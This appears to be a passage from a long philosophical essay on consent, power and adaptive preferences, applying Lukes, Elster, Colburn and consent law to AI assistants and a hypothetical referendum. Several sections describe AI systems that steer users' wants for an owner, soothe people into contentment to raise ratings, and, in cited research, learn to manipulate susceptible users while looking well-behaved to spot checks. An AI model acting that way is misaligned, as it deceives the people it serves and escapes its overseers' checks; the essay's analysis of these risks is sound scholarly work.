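If power shaped what someone wants, she would have wanted something else without it. In an open dispute this is easy to show, since the losing side has said what it wants. Where nobody objects, the researcher has to decide what people would otherwise have wanted. Dahl's colleague Nelson Polsby complained that outsiders would pick whichever wants they thought important. Raymond Wolfinger added that if people did not want what a theory predicted, the theory might be wrong.

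Lukes answers that researchers can look at what people choose where power over them is weaker. They could compare Gary with East Chicago, and few people want to breathe poisonous air. But Lukes still had to assume that cleaner air would not have put Gary's residents out of work. If residents thought it would, they may have wanted clean air all along but wanted their wages more.

He also recommends watching how people act when control over them loosens, as Gramsci did. Gramsci pointed to the Catholic Church's huge losses when the French Revolution cut it off from its members. But the revolutionaries also closed churches and pressed priests to resign, so French people had partly exchanged one influence for another. In 1981 the sociologist Ted Benton raised the general problem that a researcher cannot tell when power over people has weakened enough for their choices to be their own, or whether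 someone else's power has taken its place.

Lukes's other evidence includes the mass conversions of India's "Untouchables" to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered them hope of escaping caste discrimination. These conversions are good evidence that many of them had not freely agreed to their rank, but weaker evidence that the caste system had shaped their wants, because people who leave as soon as they can probably wanted to leave all along. Lukes's method works least well for the people his theory is about, since someone whose wants had changed might see a way out and not take it.

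### A valley in Appalachia

The political scientist John Gaventa tried to make the comparison by following one place over time. His book *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is about the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company, the American Association, had owned much of the land there since the late nineteenth century. Gaventa asked why people living with such glaring inequality so rarely rebelled.

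Gaventa compared how the valley's people behaved as power relations there changed. They offered little open resistance when the company bought up the land. Miners in the area went on strike in the early 1930s, but employers and local officials crushed the strike, and a long quiet followed. In the 1970s residents began to organize again. Gaventa concluded that all three dimensions of power had operated and reinforced one another. The valley's people lost open conflicts, found their complaints shut out of politics, and after enough defeats came to accept their position and sometimes to defend it.

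The community rebelled in some decades and not in others, which shows that it could want something else. However, the company's hold was never the only thing that changed. The Depression cut miners' wages, and by the 1960s federal programmes and the civil rights movement were bringing money, organizers and examples to follow. And a family that kept quiet after watching a strike fail may have wanted the same things as before but been too frightened or discouraged to act.

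### Pretending to agree

James Scott thinks prudence of this kind explains most apparent acceptance. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he drew on studies of slaves, serfs, Untouchables and prisoners to conclude that subordinate people act out agreement in front of the powerful and criticize them elsewhere. He called this concealed criticism, which included jokes, songs, gossip and secret worship, hidden transcripts. Slaves and peasants revolted fairly often, although they nearly always lost. Scott infers that they overestimated their chances, which is hard to explain if a ruling ideology had convinced them that change was impossible.

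Lukes replies that most of this evidence comes from societies ruled openly by force. Scott himself remarks that coercion tends to keep people from complying willingly. If so, sincere acceptance should be more common where force is less visible, though Lukes does not think this is certain.

In a later paper, *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) calls Scott's criticism of his book one of the most useful. In 2016 Donald Trump won about 80% of the vote in the four counties that contain the valley. But the wider region also had dozens of local campaigns over issues such as destructive mining and corporate control of land, which a researcher looking only at presidential votes would miss.

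### Unable to act alone

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath explains submission without relying on hidden dissent. In *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior*, Heath (2000) also asks why people help to maintain institutions that exploit them. He answers that they often face a collective action problem, in which each person does best by leaving resistance to others, although all would gain if everyone joined in.

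Suppose clean air were worth $500 a year to each of 10,000 households in Gary. Signing a petition raises the chance of a clean-air law by one in a thousand, an expected gain of 50 cents a year, but the risk that the mill will sack the signer costs the household $50 on average. The households may all understand their situation perfectly and still keep quiet, even though the law would be worth $5 million a year to them together. Heath and the philosopher Michael Rosen therefore argue, as *Ideology Critique and Game Theory* explains, that criticizing people's beliefs is an ineffective way to change things.

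Scott and Heath both have strong objections to treating silence as agreement, but these have less force in the referendum case. If voters trust that the ballot is secret, they can dissent safely, and voting no takes no more effort than voting yes. Heath's reasoning still helps explain why voters might depend on the assistant. One ballot hardly ever decides a national vote, so few people have much reason to spend an evening checking what the assistant told them.

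### What Lukes conceded

Lukes revised much of his account of power in 2005. He had defined power as affecting people against their interests, but now says this describes only domination, since powerful people can also help others. He also now treats power as a capacity, which someone can have without using. He concedes that he had written as if each person had a single set of interests, when most people have several that conflict. He denies that there is one correct list of "real interests", because what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. He still defends the idea of false consciousness, but only as the power to mislead, which he says is never fully effective except in fiction.

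These concessions make it harder to prove that a whole society is dominated. They matter less to consent theory, because Williams's principle does not depend on real interests.

Lukes also holds that people can exercise power without realizing it, provided they could have found out. On his account, a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its patients even if it never checked the effects. Cigarette makers, however, did not exercise power in this way before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. An AI company resembles the drug company because it can test whether its assistant favours the company.

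### What an assistant adds

Kogelmann (2025), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, discusses another objection, that nobody has explained how a ruling class's ideas come to dominate. An AI assistant would be an unusually clear mechanism. Suppose the mill's owner today also owned the assistant that most of Gary used. Before a vote on a clean-air law, the assistant could argue against it. When a resident asked what to raise at the next council meeting, it could suggest potholes and the library but leave out air pollution. When she asked for help planning her future, it could keep suggesting overtime and a house upwind of the mill, until it no longer occurred to her to want a cleaner city.

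Some of this shaping could happen without anyone planning it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that language models favour common ideas and phrasing, and that people who rely on the models may come to think within the same narrow range. *Polarization by Design* (2025) considers deliberate influence, using an economic model to argue that as AI makes persuasion cheaper, elites can increasingly choose public opinion, where they once had to work mostly with existing opinions.

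A mathematical model by Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes how dependence on an AI that only gives advice could grow. It tracks the share of a user's actions that follow the advice, which changes in each round of use:

next share = (1 − δ) × share + η × (1 − share)

δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the AI's messages encourage it. If δ is 0.01 and η is 0.05, a user who starts by following 10% of the AI's suggestions will follow almost half after 12 rounds and two-thirds after 24. The share eventually levels off at about 83%.

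Encouraging reliance benefits an AI only later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy for an AI rewarded for users' approval is never to encourage reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but to encourage it in sessions of 16, even if nobody instructs it to. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work. His user is like a driver who has followed a navigation app for so long that he can no longer find the way himself, but still wants to go to the same places.

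Bahrami's conceptual paper *AIgemony* (2025) applies Gramsci and Lukes to AI more directly. Bahrami argues that people could recognize and resist older forms of control but often do not notice AI's influence. That contrast seems exaggerated, since Gramsci and Lukes were trying to explain control that people did not recognize.

In one respect, AI could make such control easier to detect. Crenson had to find two similar cities to compare, but a randomized trial of a biased assistant could measure its effect on what people want, just as one could settle its effect on votes. The assistant's logs would record every option it offered, and researchers could ask users, without giving them a list, what they would most like to change about where they live. If, after a year, users of the version that favoured the mill's owner mentioned the air half as often as other users, researchers could conclude,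 without deciding what users ought to want, that the assistant had changed what they cared about.

Benton could object that the other version influences people too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that any design affects what people come to want over time. The experiment would still measure how much influence the owner's version added, which is what Williams's principle requires, although it could not reveal what people would want with no influence.

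### Telling changed wants from fear

Where no such experiment exists, researchers can still learn something from how people respond in private and when their options improve.

| Why people go along | What they would say in private | What would get them to act |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | They object | An end to the punishments |
| Collective action problem | They object | Assurance that enough others will join in |
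| Resignation | They would like something else but see no hope of it | Proof that change can work |
| Wants shaped by the ruler | They approve | Possibly nothing, even if change is safe and easy |
| Reasons of their own | They approve | New reasons |

Private interviews need real privacy, which a ruler who owned the assistant might take away. If citizens told the assistant what they once told only their friends, the ruler could read their hidden transcripts.

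People whose wants the ruler had shaped and people with their own reasons would both approve of the ruler, so even honest interviews would not tell them apart. Moving a random sample of users to a rival assistant would help. But their approval might fall only because the rival had undermined it, so another group should switch to an assistant that avoids politics.

If approval held steady, people might have good reasons for it, or the old influence might have outlasted its source, as the algorithm's influence seems to have done for the X users who kept following activists after they turned it off. To rule out lasting influence, researchers would need a comparison group that had never used the owner's assistant. After ten years, in a country where nearly everyone used it, that group would be mostly young children and recent immigrants, and neither would be a good match for everyone else.

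## Preferences that adapt to limited options

People's wants can also change without anyone influencing them, because their options have narrowed. The philosopher Jon Elster described this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster saw the fox as a problem for utilitarians, who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference hardly justifies keeping them from him.

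### How the fox changes his mind

Elster called a want of this kind an adaptive preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on his account, the change happens below awareness and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He contrasted it with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as when a runner with a ruined knee sets out to love swimming. According to Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Elster noticed that planners usually come to think better of what they can have, while people like the fox think worse of what they can't. The injured runner can therefore learn to love swimming and still admire runners.

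Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. The fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach presumably still likes ripe grapes in general, and has no good reason to make an exception of these.

Elster also suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. Suppose a woman prefers city life while she lives in the city, then moves to the country and comes to prefer life there. If she moves back and prefers the city again, her preferences are adapting to where she lives, because a preference learned from living in both places would have lasted after she returned.

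A person can settle for the best available option without her preferences adapting to it. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) imagines a teenager who would most like to compose great music, finds she lacks the talent, and studies philosophy instead. If she has always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third, her preferences haven't changed. They have adapted only if she now believes she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

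Preferences that adapt to limited options are a problem for anyone who treats approval as consent. A government can gain acceptance just by removing an alternative, without propaganda or any wish to manipulate people. Nobody needs to shape what people want, as the powerful do in Lukes's third dimension of power, and investigators who searched the government's records would find no plan to do so.

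### Contentment among the deprived

The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued against measuring people's welfare by how satisfied they say they are, because landless labourers, exhausted workers and dominated wives often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want no more than seems possible. A satisfaction survey would then make their deprivation look mild. He cited a survey that an Indian public health institute carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Yet widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Some of them may have been unwilling to complain to an interviewer.

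In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives an example that is harder to explain as reticence. Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they seem to have felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then went to local officials to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme's staff influenced them, but the women could check for themselves that the water was dirty.

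### The comfortable income

Clean water is an easy case because nobody doubts its value. In a harder, hypothetical case, AI has replaced most of a country's workers. The state pays them more than they used to earn, but they have lost the bargaining power that came with their jobs. Meanwhile, ministers have moved decisions about taxes, land and policing to bodies that citizens can't elect or remove. Nobody lies to the former workers, and ten years later 80% of them approve of the arrangement and say they never wanted political influence.

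When people say they never wanted influence, investigators can partly check the claim against their past. If Marta, a former freight clerk, says this but voted in every election and ran her union branch, she did once want influence. Her neighbour, who never voted, may be telling the truth when he says the same.

On Elster's account, Marta's approval loses its authority if she stopped wanting influence because it was out of reach, without noticing the change. The government could test for this by giving real power back to citizens in randomly chosen districts. If people there soon wanted to keep it, while people elsewhere still said they didn't care, people's wants would seem to depend on what is available to them, and the 80% would be weak evidence for the arrangement. But this wouldn't prove that people really want influence, because their new enthusiasm might also be an adaptation to their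 options.

Ben Colburn thinks Elster never properly explains what is wrong with adapting, since people also become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody objects to that. He argues that people should decide for themselves what is valuable, and that covert influences prevent this. An influence is covert, in his sense, if it couldn't explain a person's preference once she knew about it. For example, a cinema might flash single frames of ice cream during a film. A customer who learns that this is the only reason she wants ice cream must either find a reason of her own or come to see the desire as an intrusion. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they were too high.

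To apply Colburn's account, someone could tell Marta that she may have stopped caring about politics only because she lost her say in it. She might answer that she always hated meetings and would rather see her grandchildren. If that reason, which she can examine, really explains her approval, the approval is her own. If she has no answer and starts to resent the loss, the influence was probably covert.

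In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Bruckner had already argued that many adapted preferences are rational and worth pursuing, because what matters is whether the person would endorse the preference if she reflected on it. Many people really do love a town they moved to only because they couldn't afford the one they wanted. By this standard, Marta's approval counts if she would still approve after reflecting on it.

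Bruckner admits that the standard needs more work, since a person can reflect badly and still endorse the result. Enoch gives the example of a woman in a highly patriarchal society who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who endorses this wholeheartedly. Marta's case is less extreme, but after ten years without influence, she too may no longer have the standards she would once have used to judge that loss.

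Nussbaum avoids the question of how preferences form. She lists ten capabilities every society should secure for its members, such as bodily health and the ability to take an effective part in political choices. On her view, Marta's approval can't make up for the loss of a listed capability, however she came to approve. Nussbaum doesn't require anyone to use these capabilities, so the neighbour who had a vote but stayed at home had lost nothing. The obvious objection is that a philosopher wrote the list. If the former workers fully understood the arrangement and still chose it, she would have to tell them that their choice doesn't settle the matter. Locke would have agreed with her if the surrender was permanent.

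Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development work, also judges preferences partly by their content. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that a preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up in better ones. Marta is healthy, well housed and free from worry about money, so her approval is suspect only if political influence is part of basic flourishing. Khader designed her account for cases of poverty, where it works best. It gives no quick verdict on Marta, because Khader would have people from different cultures work out by discussion what flourishing includes.

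Enoch asks whether injustice to a person shaped her preference. The worse the injustice and the larger its part in forming the preference, the less her consent counts. The injustice must also shape the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano and the victim grows to love playing, that love is still the victim's own. Marta's indifference is different because losing her influence caused it. The difficulty is establishing whether the loss was unjust. If her approval is supposed to make the loss legitimate, a critic cannot discount that approval by assuming the loss was illegitimate. The critic would need an independent reason, such as that the ministers moved the decisions without asking anyone.

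Enoch avoids this problem with a simpler argument, that consent to one option over another is not consent to losing a third. A woman who becomes a man's third wife because her community offers no better alternative than spinsterhood has not agreed to the lack of other choices. Likewise, Marta may sincerely prefer a comfortable income to poverty, but nobody offered her the income together with political influence. Her approval is good evidence that the income is worth having, but not that she accepts the loss of influence.

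The approval would count for much more if the government restored that influence, guaranteed the income no matter how people used their influence, and let them have both for several years. If most of them then voted to give the decisions back to the unelected bodies, and could reverse that vote later, it would be hard to dismiss their choice as a preference adapted to limited options.

Critics worry that calling someone's preference adaptive is disrespectful and invites others to run her life. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, responds by judging the options a person has, not her preferences among them. On this approach, the criticism would fall on the ministers, and nobody would have to tell Marta that she is deluded. Enoch thinks that preferences shaped by injustice have a weaker claim to protection from interference, but he denies that this is itself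 a reason to interfere. Taking away the best of a person's bad options only makes things worse for her. Restoring Marta's influence doesn't carry this risk, since she can choose not to use it.

### An AI that can change the preferences it serves

Suppose the state puts an AI system in charge of the income scheme and trains it to maximize how satisfied recipients say they are. Marta gives low ratings when officials decide things without her. The system could raise her ratings by getting her a say in their decisions, which is slow and difficult, or by soothing her until she stops minding. If soothing works better, training will favour it, even though nobody asked for manipulation.

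*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gave an early formal statement of this problem. Developers usually train an AI system to maximize a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action according to what people want. In the paper's model, the scores depend on the person's current state of mind, and each action the AI takes helps determine the person's next state of mind. The same action can therefore be good by one set of scores and bad by another.

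In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After two showings the total is zero, and after three it is +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it expects more than two rounds. The scores alone don't show that this is wrong, because a child who hates her first violin lesson and loves the rest could give the same ones, and most people would want her teacher to carry on.

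Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement the system should serve, and found a flaw in each. These are six of them:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | Any change that the person ends up liking is a success |
| The person's at the start | The system holds people to old wants, or pushes them towards an ambition that makes them miserable |
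| The person's at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, because the disappointment comes later |
| The judgement the person would have had without the AI | The system can't help people to want better things than they otherwise would |
| Every version of the person's | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

Another of the eight rules relies on one privileged judgement, such as Yudkowsky's idealized volition, but somebody has to choose which judgement to use. Marta would have condemned the arrangement ten years ago, when she was a union organizer, but she is now a contented recipient and approves of it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can either make their systems so cautious that they do very little or decide for themselves which influences are acceptable. Better information about people's preferences wouldn't remove this choice, because the analysis already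 assumes that the system knows exactly how each person's preferences will change.

Experiments soon showed that such incentives can affect language models. Marcus Williams, Carroll and others reported in late 2024 that models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so someone checking a few conversations might notice nothing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering. The company said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Both cases show systems being rewarded for pleasing people in ways their developers hadn't intended, though neither involved a change in people's lasting preferences.

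Later theoretical work accepts that AI will influence preferences and tries to limit that influence. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system should pursue a person's well-being only in ways that don't set her immediate wants against her deeper values, and that she wouldn't regret afterwards. It also calls for bounds on manipulation. The regret rule is weak because it relies on the person's judgement after the system has influenced her. Marta regrets nothing, so the system would pass. Protection would therefore depend mostly on the bounds, and someone would still have to decide how much change is too much.

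*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population. It criticizes developers for training AI on people's current values, as if neither users nor society would change. If the state trained a new system on opinion surveys from the tenth year of the income scheme, the system would treat indifference to politics as one of the country's values. It might pass that indifference on to children who have never known anything else.

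### When AI widens what people want

AI can also change preferences for the better. Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing people may be the main purpose of an AI tutor or therapist. People may also not want something because they never had the chance to develop a taste for it. *Preference Discovery* (2018) presents a theory and an experiment about tastes that people can learn only by trying things. Trying something new means giving up something else, so people never learn some of their own preferences, and those with low incomes are less likely to learn them.

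An AI assistant could make it much easier to try things. Marta's neighbour never voted, so his indifference can't be a reaction to losing his influence, but he may never have found out whether he would enjoy using it. In one evening, an assistant could explain a dispute over a new road to him, help him write an objection and let him practise a speech to the council. If he liked it, the assistant would have influenced him, but openly enough to satisfy Colburn, because he could say exactly how he came to care about the road and still care about it.

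People can become less content when they want more. Elster noted that the Industrial Revolution may have raised people's hopes faster than it satisfied them. A utilitarian who counted only satisfied wants might then have to prefer the pre-industrial world. The women in Andhra Pradesh also became more discontented once they knew what they could ask for. If the state rewarded an AI system when recipients were satisfied, the system would therefore have an incentive not to raise their hopes, particularly for things the state didn't intend to provide.

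The owner of an assistant could also widen people's wants in only some directions. The assistant might introduce Marta to pottery, Portuguese and long-distance walking, all of which she comes to love, and never mention the council. Her life would be richer than when she was a freight clerk, and a survey would show that she had more interests. Investigators would have to check the assistant's logs to learn what it had left out.

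## Which influences make consent invalid in medicine and contract law

An assistant that never mentions the council resembles a doctor who never mentions an alternative treatment. Courts have spent decades deciding when that kind of silence invalidates a patient's consent, and centuries deciding when a lie, a threat or an abuse of trust invalidates a contract. Because they had to do this without a theory of what people really want, their tests are useful to critics of the referendum. But judges made these rules for one person agreeing to one thing, and some of the rules fail when a whole country votes.

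### From permission to informed choice

Surgeons once needed only a patient's permission to operate. They had to explain the procedure, but not its risks or alternatives, according to a legal guide from Louisiana State University.

*The Nuremberg Code* (1947), which American judges wrote into their judgment on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, requires more. People who take part in experiments must choose freely, without "force, fraud, deceit, duress, over-reaching" or similar constraint, and must understand enough to make an informed decision. Whoever runs the experiment is responsible for the quality of the consent, and the subject must be able to end the experiment. The company's head would fail this last condition because he is asking for lasting control.

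American courts later applied similar ideas to ordinary treatment. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by a federal appeals court in Washington. Jerry Canterbury, who was 19, had an operation for back pain in 1959. His surgeon knew that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis, but didn't tell him, and told his mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. A day later Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he couldn't move his legs. The surgeon testified that mentioning the risk might put patients off surgery they needed.

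Most American courts at the time judged whether a doctor had told a patient enough by what other doctors usually disclosed. The D.C. Circuit thought this let the profession decide how much patients could know. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. A doctor may stay silent in an emergency, or if the disclosure itself would harm the patient, but not just because the patient might refuse treatment.

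The UK Supreme Court set a similar rule for British doctors much later, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which often makes babies large, so there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk, and testified that most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. Complications during the birth left Montgomery's son with serious disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would care about, or that they should know their particular patient would care about.

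The obstetrician's explanation was the best evidence against her own side, because it showed that the risk mattered to patients and that Montgomery would probably have chosen differently. After the referendum, critics would have similar evidence if the company's records showed that its staff had kept a fact out of the assistant's answers because they expected voters who knew it to vote no. The critics could then cite the company's own prediction without claiming to know voters' minds themselves.

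Without such records, courts must infer what the person would have done. *Canterbury*'s test is what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, since a patient who has already been injured will naturally say he would have refused. That test handles hindsight sensibly but works badly for a vote, because a judge would have to decide how a prudent citizen votes, which the referendum was supposed to leave to the citizens.

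### How much patients understand

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that a patient authorizes treatment autonomously when she acts intentionally, with substantial understanding, and without influences that control her decision. They say that coercion always controls a person, that persuasion by reasons never does, and that whether manipulation does depends on how hard it is to resist. They also distinguish autonomous authorization from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signed form. The 60% vote is consent by the rules, but whether it is also autonomous authorization depends on what the assistant did to the half who consulted it.

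Patients often consent without understanding what they are agreeing to. In 2015, Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of people in clinical trials. About three-quarters knew they could leave at any time, but only about half understood that chance decided which treatment they got. In 2012, Jane Weeks and colleagues reported a survey of 1,193 Americans who had received chemotherapy for advanced lung or bowel cancer, which it very rarely cures. Among the lung cancer patients, 69% did not report understanding that chemotherapy was not at all likely to cure them, as did 81% of the bowel cancer patients. Patients who thought their doctors communicated very well were more likely to be mistaken. Satisfaction with an AI assistant's explanations is probably no better a sign that a voter understands the question.

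If courts strictly required substantial understanding, much medical consent would be invalid. The same standard would invalidate most votes, including many of the 40% cast against. Courts avoid this by mostly examining the doctor's conduct. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the risks, and "bombarding" her with technical information or routinely collecting a signature doesn't meet that duty. A similar rule for referendums would examine the company's conduct and set no test for voters, so nobody could use it to exclude them, as Mississippi's registrars used their test. But doctors have this duty because patients depend on them for information. Candidates don't normally owe voters the same duty, so the company's duty would have to rest on the assistant's role as an adviser.

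### Lies, threats and one-sided bargains

In contract law, people can usually escape an agreement if a false statement of fact, called a misrepresentation, led them into it, even if they could have found out the truth. In *Redgrave v Hurd*, an English case of 1881, a solicitor overstated his income to a man who was buying his house and joining his practice. The buyer didn't take the chance to check the papers, but the court still released him. By this standard, if the assistant lied about the hospital contracts, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the accounts were public.

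A half-truth can also count as misrepresentation. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), the seller's particulars described farms as let to tenants but omitted that the tenants had given notice to leave. An AI assistant that listed its owner's forty successes but not his forty failures would be doing much the same. But contract law permits more silence than medical law does, because a seller who says nothing about a defect usually commits no misrepresentation.

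Duress means obtaining an agreement by illegitimate threats. In *Barton v Armstrong*, an Australian dispute that the Privy Council in London decided in 1973, a company chairman threatened to have a colleague murdered. The colleague signed a deed in the chairman's favour, perhaps partly because he thought it was good business. The judges held that the threats amounted to duress if they were one of his reasons for signing, and that the chairman had to prove they were not.

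The judges took this approach to mixed reasons from fraud cases, so it could help a voter the assistant had lied to, even though nobody threatened her. If she also had a small reason of her own for voting yes, that would not make the result valid, though it might under Williams's remark about the "sole reason" for a belief. The approach is limited because a lie could be one reason among several for each of a million votes without changing enough of them to change the outcome.

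Courts may also refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable, which usually means that one side had no real choice and the terms grossly favour the other. The D.C. Circuit relied on this idea in a 1965 case about a Washington furniture store that sold goods on credit. If a customer missed a payment on her latest purchase, the contract let the store take back everything she had bought there over several years. The terms of the referendum are at least as one-sided, because voters can't take back what they give. But voters had a real choice, since they could vote no and keep the government they had. Locke's objection that people have no right to give away some powers is a better argument against those terms.

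### The presumption of undue influence

Undue influence is the doctrine that fits the referendum best. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her home as security for her husband's business debts and later said that he had misused his influence over her. Lord Nicholls, in the main opinion, quoted a judge's phrase from 1807, that the question is "how the intention was produced". Williams asked much the same about how acceptance is produced.

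Direct proof is rare, because husbands and wives talk in private. Courts therefore allow an inference, which they reach in steps.

First, the person complaining must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient, solicitor and client or parent and child, courts assume that influence existed and won't hear evidence against it. They don't assume this in marriage, and banks seldom have such influence over their customers. An AI company would no doubt compare itself to a bank, but Lord Nicholls said that the amount of trust matters more than the type of relationship. Someone who has asked an assistant about her medicines, debts and children for ten years could probably show enough trust, while someone who used it only for recipes could not.

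Next, she must show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Otherwise courts would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. In the classic case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it almost all her property. The judges asked whether the gift was too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to explain. By the same test, voting for a party that promises lower taxes needs no explanation, but giving a company executive lasting command of the army does. Supporters might answer that the country was in danger and its politicians had failed, but under a House of Lords ruling, the greater the disadvantage to the person, the stronger the explanation must be.

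Once she has shown both things, the other side must produce evidence that he didn't abuse his position. In an 1881 case, a father in financial trouble had persuaded his inexperienced children to mortgage their inheritance for his debts. He never came to court, so the children won. This step is the most useful part of the doctrine for the referendum, because only the company has the logs and the version of the assistant that was running before the vote, and a critic could not prove manipulation without them. If the burden shifted, a company that refused to hand them over would lose.

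One way to rebut the inference is to show that she had independent advice. The House of Lords told lawyers that in future they must meet a wife without her husband and explain in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. The lawyer must also tell her that the decision is hers alone and ask whether she wants to go ahead. But the lawyer doesn't have to approve of the deal, because adults may make bad bargains. The sisterhood in *Allcard*, by contrast, forbade its members to seek outside advice without the superior's permission.

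Lord Nicholls accepted that someone can fully understand what she is doing and still be acting under another person's influence, so legal advice does not always protect her. The wives' lawyers argued that the advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade. Lord Nicholls was troubled by its quality but still let the same solicitor act for husband and wife, mainly to save the couple money. This compromise would be much harder to defend in a referendum, where the equivalent would be letting the assistant advise voters about its owner. Designers of a vote could make independent advice part of the process.

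### When someone else tells the lie

The company's head might say he knew nothing about any bias. An engineer might have added it, or the model might have guessed what its owner wanted, as Grok did. The banks in *Etridge* were in a similar position, because they benefited from influence that the husbands had misused.

Under the traditional English rule, the wife escaped only if the bank knew what her husband had done. Since a 1993 decision, she also escapes if the circumstances should have alerted the bank and it took no reasonable steps to protect her. The bank must make sure that somebody explains the risks to her, but it doesn't have to find out whether her husband pressured her. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025) extended this rule. A couple had remortgaged their house for £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of the loan would pay off the man's own debts.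 Three lower courts treated the loan as a joint one that needed no special care. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a bank must take the protective steps whenever more than a trivial part of a loan to a couple pays one partner's debts. The judges preferred a clear rule to weighing each loan, partly because lenders can follow it cheaply.

On this reasoning, the company's head could not rely on his ignorance, because he knew that half the country might ask his own product about him and he could have had outsiders test its answers. The case is harder if a foreign government secretly tampered with the assistant and he could not have known, because a bank in that position would keep its security.

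Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when a third party has lied to the person giving it. Tom Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), argues that people waive only the rights they intend to waive. If someone would have refused had she known a certain fact, she didn't intend to permit what happened. On this reasoning, who misled her affects only who deserves blame, not whether her consent was valid. Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum replied in 2018 that this explanation has very implausible implications, because an important mistake could then void consent even when nobody had lied. They distinguish two requirements. The person must understand what she is agreeing to, which takes fairly little knowledge, and the person asking must not control her decision by deceiving her. A lie by an unconnected third party can violate the first requirement but not the second.

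Bromwich and Millum's view suits private dealings, where the other party may have relied on the agreement. The bank, for example, would lose the money it lent through no fault of its own. A candidate has given the voters nothing that he would need to recover. If a court annuls a vote that a foreign government's lies decided, he becomes a candidate again, and the citizens still have to decide whether to elect him. Dougherty's view therefore seems better for elections, at least where the lies probably changed the result. Williams's principle would not cover this case, because it discounts only acceptance that the ruler's own power produced.

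### Too many true facts

AI out-argues skilled people largely by offering more information, so a voter might hear dozens of true claims in a few minutes. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, argues that it is not irrational to be persuaded by them. Someone who hears a chatbot's good arguments for lower taxes, thinks about them and changes her mind has responded to evidence. The alternative is usually to think alone or ask friends, and few people have a well-informed friend for every subject. McKenna also doubted that AI would ever be much more persuasive than people. That looks less plausible after Hackenburg's experiments, but the argument about rationality doesn't depend on it.

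Judges wouldn't set a contract aside because the seller had given too many good reasons. The *Montgomery* court warned against bombarding patients with information they couldn't be expected to grasp. A voter might easily grasp an AI's simple claims but have no time to check them. Many countries deal with a similar problem in doorstep selling by letting customers cancel for some days after they sign, without having to show that the seller lied. A voter who talks to an AI a month before the vote has time to think and hear replies, unlike one who talks to it on her way to the polling station.

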